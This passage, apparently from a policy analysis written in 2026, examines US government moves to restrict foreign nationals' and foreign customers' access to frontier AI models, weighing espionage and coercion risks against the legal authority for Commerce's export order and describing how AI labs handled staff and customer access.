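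A supporter could accept all of this and still think it reasonable to exclude 124 innocent people if the stolen model would help a hostile state attack hospitals or build weapons. But that argument depends on the ban being as effective as the table implies. An intelligence service that can no longer use a foreign employee may pay an American one instead, and the lab would then have excluded 124 people only to delay the theft. Finding a willing American is probably harder, so the ban would do some good, but less than the table implies.

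The table also treats all 1,000 employees as equally dangerous, but an insider in sales is a much smaller problem than one who can copy the weights. If only 20 people can copy them, and four insiders are spread at random through the company, there is about an 8% chance that at least one insider is among the 20. The lab could reduce the risk to its weights by limiting access in this way, without considering anyone's nationality. This would protect methods less well, because researchers carry those in their heads.

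### Pressure from Beijing

In January 2026, Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and 10 other Republican senators wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright with concerns about the Genesis Mission, the administration's AI program at the national laboratories. They wrote that Chinese researchers with no apparent link to their government "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime" to hand over what they learn (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

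Cotton returned to the subject in June, joined by Senator Mike Lee of Utah. According to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026), they asked how the Energy Department's security rules account for China's National Intelligence Law, which they said requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services on request.

The argument about coercion is harder to answer than the one about theft, because it applies to people who have done nothing wrong and don't want to. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco might like her job, intend to stay and have never had any contact with an intelligence officer, so a background check would find nothing. If an official visits her parents in Chengdu two years later and hints that her father could lose his pension, she may become a security risk, and her employer would have no way of knowing.

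The senators also made the much stronger claim that Chinese nationals at the laboratories "will turn everything they know over to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but gave no evidence that all or even most of them do. The Washington Times reports that, according to the CIA, Chinese espionage at the nuclear-weapons laboratories in the 1990s gave China secrets about every warhead the United States had deployed. That is a good reason to take China's intelligence services seriously, but it isn't evidence of what a typical Chinese scientist does.

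None of the three AI cases involves a known threat against an employee or a relative. A Chinese company offered Ding a job, prosecutors say a Saudi royal offered one to Alfozan, and xAI says Li left for a competitor. This is only weak evidence that coercion is rare, because a researcher under threat would have strong reasons to hide it and might keep hiding it after an arrest to protect their family.

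The National Intelligence Law may matter less than the senators suggest. A government willing to threaten someone's parents can do so without a statute, and Saudi Arabia or Russia could use the same method. A government has power over an employee abroad when it can reach something she cares about, usually family or property. Citizenship is a rough guide to that. A nationality limit would not cover a naturalized American whose parents live in Chengdu, although she is as exposed as her Chinese colleague, and it would exclude a Chinese citizen who grew up in Canada and has no close relatives in China.

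Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national-security team, takes nearly the opposite view from Cotton. In April 2026 she called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. Faster citizenship might strengthen researchers' attachment to the United States and make it easier for them to bring close family over. It would also exempt them from any rule about foreign persons, but it would not make relatives who stayed in China any safer.

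US arms-export rules already allow for judging people by their individual ties as well as by nationality. According to Just Security, nationality alone does not prohibit access under one provision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military equipment and the technical information behind it. Employers can instead check whether someone has substantial contacts with certain countries. But the government also has a policy of refusing ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals. The officials who run these controls evidently think nationality is sometimes enough reason to refuse, at least for weapons technology.

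The possibility of coercion gives a frontier lab good reason to ask the few people with the most sensitive access about their families abroad, and to make sure no one can hand over the weights alone. It is also a reason not to fire employees for what they disclose. An employee who expects to lose her job for reporting a threat against her parents will probably keep quiet.

### Models that are dangerous to share

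The argument about dangerous models is that if a model can find ways into banks and power grids, or help someone build a weapon, letting a person use it freely may be dangerous even if that person is not a spy and no one steals the weights.

In his letter, Banks also wrote that future AI systems able to quickly "automate large amounts of AI research and development" may pose "new kinds of risks", and he cited industry experts' concern that people might lose control of them. Someone with unlimited use of such a model would have something close to a research department. If she worked for a foreign government, she could use it on that government's problems without copying any files.

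David Sacks relied on the same idea when he defended the June order by arguing that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails. The concern applies more strongly to a lab's employees, because they often use models with fewer guardrails than the public gets.

This is a convincing reason to limit access, but an incomplete reason to limit it by nationality. The danger depends on what the model can do and what the user wants. An American who asks an unrestricted model how to spread a disease gets the same answer as a Canadian would. Excluding only the Canadian requires the further claim that foreigners are more likely to misuse the model, which brings back the questions about theft and coercion.

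A narrower version of the argument works better. The law distinguishes between American and foreign employees when a model's answer is controlled technology. Just Security, which opposes a general ban, accepts that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain tests that try to draw weapons instructions from a model, because the labs could not get ITAR licenses for those employees. It would let them keep using models for other work.

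Logging gives a lab some protection against this kind of misuse, because a person who asks for hundreds of attack methods unrelated to her job will leave a conspicuous record. It will not stop a determined employee from memorizing something useful.

Excluding foreign researchers could also make a dangerous model less safe if they are the people who know how to repair its safeguards, as Rozenshtein warned about the June order.

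### Whether vetting can keep up

Cotton and his colleagues doubt that anyone can properly assess foreign researchers individually. In their January letter, they wrote that vetting is insufficient, can overwhelm the Energy Department's counterintelligence staff, and cannot reliably identify which scientists have ties to the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 98 million members.

They have large numbers to point to. In recent years the department had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to the national laboratories, without counting green-card holders. The June letter gave figures for fiscal year 2025:

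- about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
- about 2,100 formal jobs
- more than 5,000 occasions on which Chinese nationals used laboratory facilities, in person or remotely.

Adding these figures together would not give the number of people, since a physicist with a long-term assignment who uses a particle accelerator 30 times could account for 31 entries. The figures also cover very different kinds of access. The senators themselves mention unclassified research programs in their questions to the department, and a visitor who uses a microscope for a week does not have the same access as an employee on a sensitive computing project.

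The senators asked Wright in January to bar Chinese nationals from the laboratories completely. Cotton and Lee had already introduced a bill in March 2025, the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, to restrict access by nationals of adversarial countries. The bill applies to Energy Department laboratories and would not stop OpenAI or Google from employing anyone.

A frontier lab has an easier problem than the Energy Department in one respect. It does not host thousands of visiting scientists, and it can decide how many employees need access to its model weights. If 15 do, it has 15 difficult investigations to carry out. The size of the Chinese Communist Party does not make these investigations harder, but it does make asking about party membership less useful. Roughly one person in 14 in China is a member, many for career reasons, and an American employer cannot check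 the answer.

In other respects companies are worse placed than the government. They have no access to intelligence files, and California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, restricts how they can investigate people. An employer there that hires an outside firm to report on a candidate must describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report, which could show a spy what the company knows about him. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

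xAI says it ran background checks on employees who might see its data, so the word "unvetted", used for foreign workers at AI companies in the headline of the Fox News report, is too simple for at least one developer. xAI still ended up suing Li. An ordinary check looks for things like a criminal record or a false degree, and would be unlikely to reveal that an engineer planned to copy files 17 months after joining.

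Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter state espionage. The head of Strider, a company that tracks such espionage, said that governments now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives complain the help is often one-sided.

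The senators are right that vetting is slow and unreliable, and a company that relied on it alone would be taking a considerable risk. Under a ban, though, the company would still have to vet its American employees and green-card holders, and it might do so less carefully if managers believed the ban had dealt with the problem. The better answer to weak vetting is to give fewer people dangerous access and to check those people more closely. Opponents also argue that a ban would drive talented researchers to foreign competitors.

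### Hacking and distillation

A foreign government can try to steal an American model without an employee's help, by having hackers break into the developer's network from abroad and copy the weights. The reports that a China-linked group may have gained access to Mythos, for example, did not suggest that an Anthropic employee had helped.

A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. It collects those answers by asking the stronger model a very large number of questions through the same interface that paying customers use, so nobody has to enter the building or break into a computer. It is unclear whether this is even theft of a trade secret, because the developer sells the answers to the public. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* treats that as the harder legal question and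 expresses little doubt that the weights themselves qualify as trade secrets.

Excluding foreign staff protects less than it seems to if hackers can steal the weights and competitors can imitate the model from outside. A lab with vulnerable servers would be making a poor choice if it spent its security budget on screening employees by nationality.

Insiders still matter. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities, but it does not reveal the code, the weights, or the failed experiments that taught the developer which methods to avoid. An experienced researcher may know all of that. Insiders can also make hacking much easier, for example by telling an attacker where the weights are stored or by plugging in a device. As developers improve their defenses against outsiders, a foreign intelligence service will have more reason to look for an insider, and it may well choose an American.

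## Did the Commerce Department have the legal power to do this?

Commerce could probably have required Anthropic to get a license before giving a Chinese employee the weights of Mythos 5, but it had a much weaker case for requiring one before a Canadian customer could type a question into Fable 5. The June 12 letter covered both, and no court ruled on it.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep American products away from certain foreign military-intelligence services.

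### Emerging technologies

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Secretary place "interim controls" on new technologies that are essential to national security, for example by "informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly allowed the Secretary to impose these controls by letter.

However, this power covers only technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. In that process, several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, must consider how the technology is developing abroad, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

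Anthropic released the two models on June 9 and received the letter three days later, which left no time for a public comment period on them. Commerce could reply that it only has to identify a broader category, such as advanced AI models, and can do so before a particular model exists. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), asking whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. They requested an answer by June 26.

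The worldwide scope is a smaller problem under this statute. When the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider which countries already face export restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what purpose. The section does not forbid a worldwide license requirement, but a rule that treats Canada the same as China shows little sign that anyone considered these factors.

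The statute also has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. Section 4817 applies this exception through a cross-reference, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit on sanctions law that export controls lack. If a court decided that an AI model or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick could not use this legal basis and would have to rely on the regulation.

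### Military intelligence

The regulation is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" if there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in certain countries will get or use the item. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus others such as Iran and North Korea. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first, and the item doesn't have to be on its control list.

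The regulation covers intelligence organizations within the armed services, such as Russia's GRU. It does not cover China's civilian Ministry of State Security, although a neighboring section deals with other government intelligence bodies. Harvard Law Review criticizes Lutnick for never explaining which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. He may not have needed to, because BIS can also act on the risk that a military-intelligence organization will obtain the item, which is the risk his letter cited, according to Reuters.

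A model that finds security flaws and writes code to exploit them would interest the GRU. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports this concern, but calls a worldwide requirement based on it "without precedent".

Commerce's best defense is that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Russian officer might open an Anthropic account through a front company in Toronto rather than in his own name from Moscow, and a license requirement for Russia alone would miss him. But this reasoning would justify a worldwide requirement for almost anything a hostile intelligence service might want, so the list of countries and the limit to "specific exports" would mean very little.

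This ground was also harsh on Anthropic's foreign staff, because BIS reviews license applications under it with a presumption of denial. A Canadian engineer who needed a license to use Mythos 5 therefore faced a likely refusal as well as a delay.

### Is a model "technology"?

To count as "technology", a model would have to be information needed to develop, produce or use something else. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify what Mythos 5 or Fable 5 is needed to make or use. The word "models" does appear in the EAR's definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996.

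The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 under President Biden. It put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list but did not address whether a whole model, as users encounter it, is technology. The rule therefore helps Commerce argue that it can control weights, but helps much less with the claim that it can control a running model.

Harvard Law Review writes that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, but *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry for weights as "currently not enforced". Commerce announced the rescission that May but left the entry on its list until November 2026. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, his department had a published control on weights that it refused to enforce, and it used other powers to impose a broader one.

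Rozenshtein suggests another legal route. Export controls already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that explains how to develop or use them might itself count as technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. An answer that the model has not yet written is also only potential technology. Rozenshtein's theory could support an order to block certain answers, but it fits poorly with an order that also covered a French student's essay questions.

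### Is remote use an export?

BIS had answered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how it applies its rules to a company's situation.

In the first, BIS (2009) considered a company that rented out computing power over the internet, letting customers run their own programs on its machines. BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the company was not sending its customers any goods, software or technology. It added that the company did not have to ask customers their nationality. In 2026, Anthropic switched off two models because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality.

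The second opinion, in 2011, concerned cloud companies whose foreign IT staff might see customers' controlled technology on the servers. BIS decided that these companies were not making deemed exports. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) explained that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the customer, not the provider.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to the way people use Claude. Customers abroad ran an application on American servers without downloading it, sending in their data and getting back the results. BIS found "no export of software", even where a foreign government used encryption programs that would otherwise have needed a license, but it warned that there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement.

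All three opinions were still on BIS's website after the June letter, and companies throughout the cloud industry rely on them. They don't settle the matter, because the 2009 opinion states that different facts may lead to different obligations, and Anthropic supplies much more than computing power. Its model writes the answer, which may contain technical knowledge the customer didn't have before. Commerce could use the warning in the 2014 opinion to argue that this is an export of technology.

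The Commerce Department could also point to distillation, which lets remote users copy some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult, and BIS still does not treat giving a foreign person object code in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly because someone might laboriously copy the model from them.

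Commerce could treat access to Fable 5 as an export only if typing a prompt counts as receiving the model. But in that case, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to the general public, and the EAR does not cover software that its owner has published. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exception. Mythos 5 does not raise the same difficulty because only selected partners had it.

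Congress has been considering a bill that would fill the gap, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation. The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary decides the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Senators from both parties had introduced their own version in December 2025. The House bill was still in a Senate committee in late June, according to Policy Soup's page on the bill.

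Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the House bill, told colleagues that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record (2026). Five months later, Commerce acted as though they did. Lawler's statement weakens the department's position but doesn't settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, and no one discussed chatbots.

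The bill would matter to foreign researchers as well as customers, because its definition requires only that the person be somewhere other than where the item is physically located. A Canadian in San Francisco who uses a model running in a Virginia data center would meet that definition.

Commerce has one power over services that doesn't depend on an export. When BIS issued its military-intelligence rules in January 2021, it noted that the 2018 Act also covers what Americans do in connection with foreign military-intelligence services. Commerce could use this power to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but not to cut off all Canadians.

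### Can Commerce control one company by letter?

Using a letter is the least doubtful part of the order, because both the statute and the regulation allow individual notices. BIS has sent such letters to chip companies for years, including some to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters often come before a broader public rule. The letters usually concern particular customers or a particular country.

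Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies consult the public and lets people sue over unreasonable decisions. A company that receives a letter can therefore mainly argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. This makes the comment period in section 4817 more important, because it is one of the few procedural steps in the export statute itself.

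A letter is still a poor way to make general policy. Other developers can't read it to find out whether their models might be next, and Commerce doesn't have to explain why it singled out one company. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of new models and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. The order left Commerce's existing powers in place, but Anthropic had little reason to expect a license requirement so soon.

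### Employees and customers

The government has a stronger legal case when an employee can read the source code or copy the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the "cleanest fit" for export controls. An employee who only types prompts into an internal model is in much the same legal position as a customer, even if the model is more dangerous than the public version.

The employee must also receive something. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and that a brief look at an item may not be one either. An engineer who has permission to open the weights but never does has probably received no export.

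Even a clear export needs a license only if a rule requires one, so the employee's citizenship matters. Showing the weights to Wei, the hypothetical Chinese engineer, after he moves to San Francisco would count as an export to China, which the military-intelligence regulation names. Showing them to Anna, his Canadian colleague, would count as an export to Canada, and Commerce would have to explain why it feared the weights would be diverted from there.

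| Person and access | Is it an export? | Does the military-intelligence ground fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese employee who handles source code or weights | Yes for source code, probably for weights | Plausibly |
| Canadian employee who handles source code or weights | Yes for source code, probably for weights | Doubtful |
| Chinese employee who only prompts the model | Probably not | Plausibly, if it is an export |
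| Canadian customer who only prompts the model | Probably not | Doubtful |

Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, expressly "including deemed exports and reexports" in the wording Reddie quotes. It did not exempt ordinary customers abroad, although the legal case for restricting them was weaker because their use of the model was the hardest to describe as an export.

A more careful official could avoid the dispute over remote use by controlling only source code and weights. The whole burden would then fall on the lab's foreign staff, so the strongest legal objections to the June letter offer little protection to the researchers who work most closely with the models.

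### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and lost access to the model along with everyone else. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and signaling that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law. Legion also used the argument about informational materials.

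The case ended without a ruling. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to a Law360 headline cited in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. This is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day, but if every company follows it, judges will have few chances to decide what Commerce may do. A foreign employee who loses access to her work would also have to rely on her employer to negotiate for her.

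### The request for standards

On August 3, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and four other Democrats wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials, asking them to explain the administration's policy and reply within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous, and how a company can present evidence or appeal.

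They also asked whether the administration intends to use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, under what legal authority, and how officials would avoid cutting off foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk". One of the signers, Chris Coons of Delaware, had co-sponsored the Senate version of the remote-access bill, so he evidently wanted Commerce to have this power but had doubts about how it had used it in June.

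The administration does not appear to have publicly answered the senators or the four House members. On the day of Gillibrand's letter, it announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June executive order, but it did not release the framework, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026).

Mayer Brown had suggested a more orderly approach, in which BIS would define the capabilities that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category of its list, so every developer could see the threshold. As of early December 2026, BIS does not seem to have done this. Its November rule on remote access deals with chips. No published rule appears to require a license before a frontier developer's foreign staff can use its models.

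Commerce can still send another letter, and it does not publish these letters. Another developer could already have received one, and its foreign employees might be the first to notice.

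## Did other developers restrict their foreign staff?

The evidence does not show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft barred any of their staff from models by nationality. This conclusion is firmer for OpenAI than for the other four, because its employees have described internal discussions to reporters several times. Anthropic did face a nationality limit, but only for 18 days and only because the Commerce Department imposed it.

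The order to Anthropic can't have caused the tighter screening at Google or the closed project groups at OpenAI that some news reports describe, because both came before it. The reports also describe an OpenAI model released only in the United States, but that restriction applied to customers, not staff.

The sources for these reports also differ in how much they could know. OpenAI knows which customers it allowed to use its product. An unnamed person close to a company may be right about a new security rule, but outsiders can't tell how much of it that person saw. Someone who predicts a restriction may know no more than the reader does.

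### What officials considered before the order

After the June 12 letter, the technology news site The Information reported concern at OpenAI and other companies about a crackdown on foreign AI talent. Just Security cites the same story as the original source for the earlier proposal to bar foreign employees from frontier models. The June executive order omitted that proposal after companies objected.

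Such a rule would have limited staff by nationality at every US lab, whereas Lutnick's letter covered two models from one company. It is hard to judge how close the government came to adopting it. Just Security does not name the officials or say whether they meant all foreign employees or only those from countries such as China. The report is decent evidence that someone in the administration favored the limit and that companies took it seriously enough to object, but it does not establish that anyone wrote the limit into a draft.

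President Trump signed the order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on June 2. It directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that agencies had until August to set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

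Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the program for testing models before release should be, which delayed the order. That dispute makes a parallel one over foreign employees easier to believe, but doesn't confirm it.

Other officials seem to have expected foreign researchers to stay at the labs. A week before the letter to Anthropic, the president signed a memorandum telling security agencies to offer to help willing labs vet their personnel. That help would have been much less useful if the government had already decided to shut out every foreign employee.

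The Pentagon was more openly suspicious. In March 2026, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's conflict with the company, according to the Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot. This is better evidence of an official's views than the story about the executive order, because Michael put his name to it. But he was defending his department in a lawsuit and had good reason to list every concern he could. Having ties to China is also different from being a foreign national, since an American citizen can have such ties and a Canadian on a work visa may have none.

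After the June letter became public, some journalists expected its restrictions to reach other labs. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reasoned that other labs would face the same restrictions if the order was policy and not just retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It suggested that developing frontier models might even become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. A Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026) also described the order as a possible precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

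These inferences were sensible in mid-June, but they depended on the order lasting. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls after two weeks, and his department dropped the remaining requirement four days later. Just Security points out that this settlement covered only the two models, so officials could still take similar action against a future model from any lab. A Canadian researcher at Google might reasonably worry about that even though her access hasn't changed.

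### OpenAI's security rules before the order

In June 2024, two years before the order, the Financial Times reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and job candidates more strictly, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. People who worked directly with the companies told the newspaper that the companies feared foreign governments would use compromised workers to get data and intellectual property. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia had also encouraged some of the companies they invest in to do more vetting.

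People who work with a company's security staff are well placed to notice that screening has become stricter, but they may know less about how the company uses the results. OpenAI could check every candidate's employment history and outside contacts, or it could look harder at candidates from China, which would come much closer to a nationality limit. The reported fear of Chinese espionage makes the second approach plausible, but it is also a reason to check everyone, since a Chinese agency can recruit an American.

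Whatever the screening involved, it didn't ban Chinese staff. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national-security team estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens and said they included Chinese nationals, according to the Washington Post report. Mulligan was speaking publicly about her own employer, so this is fairly good evidence. It doesn't show whether those employees could use the strongest internal models or work with the weights.

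In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, citing several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI reportedly sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January that it had allegedly trained using data from ChatGPT.

OpenAI called part of its system "information tenting". Futurism reported that the company increasingly limited how many employees could see sensitive information, such as new algorithms, and where they could discuss it. For example, an engineer working on a new training method could discuss it with others in her "tent", but not with a colleague outside it, even if both were American. OpenAI also cut its computers off from the internet unless someone approved a connection, so an employee could not simply send files to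 an outside server.

These security rules apply to all staff, and whether a researcher can discuss a project depends on being inside its tent, not on nationality. A manager could still exclude Chinese colleagues by never assigning them to sensitive projects, and the written rule would look the same. Detecting this would require comparing the people in each tent with equally qualified people outside it, and only OpenAI has the records to do that.

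OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to a particular incident, according to The Decoder. The people close to the company attributed them more to DeepSeek. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had already begun the work and DeepSeek's success made it seem more urgent. But tents would have done little to stop what DeepSeek allegedly did, because distillation doesn't require an employee's help. Tents protect against researchers taking knowledge of unpublished methods with them when they leave.

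The Decoder also reports that OpenAI was responding to warnings from US officials about industrial espionage, particularly by China. So the government was already influencing how labs treated their staff in 2025, through advice and without a license requirement. As far as these reports show, this led to tighter security for all staff.

### OpenAI's reaction to the June letter

On the weekend after Lutnick's letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, messaged staff about it on Slack. He said OpenAI had argued strongly to the government that keeping a lead in AI requires recruiting top talent from every country. He also wrote that much was still unknown and that OpenAI was trying to work out what the action against Anthropic meant for the rest of the industry. The Information reported the message, and The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026)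 summarized that report.

Kwon would have known what OpenAI had told the government, but his message is public only through a third-hand account. He also had a reason to reassure worried colleagues. Still, an executive who had just agreed to cut off foreign staff would be unlikely to send them this message, because they would find out when they next tried to log in. The message is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI was resisting a nationality limit in mid-June and had not yet imposed one.

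Kwon's message fits well with the account that officials had suggested barring foreign employees before the executive order, but both come from The Information, so they are not independent.

The State of AI adds that Anthropic's competitors were already preparing for the government to treat them the same way, but it does not describe any preparations. A company might have asked its lawyers to count its foreign staff or draft a plan for a sudden order, neither of which would restrict any employee.

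One online commenter was more pessimistic, warning that unless something changed, OpenAI researchers on visas would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months and then be unable to do their jobs. The warning concerned a nationality limit, and its reference to visas identified the people at risk more accurately than many news reports did.

But the post is a prediction, and both the author's identity and the date are unclear. The author may have worked at OpenAI and heard something from a manager, or may have read about Anthropic and assumed OpenAI would be next. The wording also implies that researchers on visas still had access at the time. The post is therefore evidence that someone feared a restriction, but only weak evidence that one was coming.

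### Why the GPT-5.6 preview limited customers

On Wednesday, June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a question-and-answer session that the company would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. The Information reported this, citing two people familiar with the matter. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

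A source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Altman discussed the model that Wednesday with Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

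OpenAI began the preview on Friday, June 26, with about 20 companies, Axios reported. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described the customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That sounds more like notifying officials than asking their permission. Altman's memo and the Axios report suggest that the government had a veto, which would make the preview less voluntary. On either account, the government reviewed a list of outside organizations.

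eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, explains that the partners in the preview were based in the United States. OpenAI said that the partners' employees overseas would also have access. News outlets described the preview as "US-only", which could be misread as a ban on foreign users.

Access to GPT-5.6 depends on whether the employer is on the list, not on the employee's citizenship. Suppose a New York bank is on the list and a Toronto bank is not. The New York bank can give the model to a Canadian analyst in its Toronto office, but the Toronto bank can't give it to anyone, even an American analyst at its Manhattan branch.

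"Overseas employees" include some Americans posted abroad, but most of a US company's staff in London or Bangalore will be foreign nationals. A rule that lets them use the model is therefore very different from the June 12 order, under which Anthropic would have needed a license for each of those foreign nationals.

OpenAI's announcement of the preview does not mention any limit on the company's own staff. It would be odd if a partner's French engineer in Paris could use GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's own French engineer in San Francisco could not. OpenAI also had a lot of work to do on the model that spring and summer. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a powerful AI chip, to run automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and people had to design those tests and fix what failed. This does not show that every foreign employee had access, but the preview gives no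 reason to think OpenAI took it away.

The preview started on the same day that Lutnick let Anthropic and more than 100 other organizations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees. By June 26, both companies' strongest models were available only to listed organizations, which could let their foreign staff use them. Officials evidently now cared more about which organizations received a model than about its users' citizenship. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that a lab had held back its best model from general release over concerns about its capabilities. The limit on customers had spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, but the limit on foreign staff had not.

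OpenAI went along with the preview but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, security teams and "global partners". This is an objection to losing customers. If the government had also asked OpenAI to exclude its own researchers, the company would probably have complained about that too, at least privately, and Kwon's message shows that it was willing to argue the point.

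U.S. senators also distinguished between the two cases in their August letter to the administration. They wrote that Commerce's June 12 directive covered foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States, while OpenAI "limited public access" to GPT-5.6. They asked separately for the government's standards on "foreign-national access" and "customer access."

### OpenAI after the October arrest

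Three later events at OpenAI might look like a campaign against foreign employees, although each concerns something else.

*OpenAI settles US claim it favoured visa workers* (Stan, 2026) reported on August 4, 2026, that OpenAI would pay $3.2 million to settle a Justice Department claim that it had favored workers on temporary visas over Americans when hiring for jobs connected with green-card applications. Before sponsoring a foreign worker for a green card, an American employer usually has to advertise the job and show that it could not find a qualified US worker. The settlement may make OpenAI more careful about how it advertises such jobs, but it doesn't affect which employees may use a model.

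That autumn, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. If OpenAI would have dismissed an American for the same conduct, it was enforcing a security rule that covers all staff.

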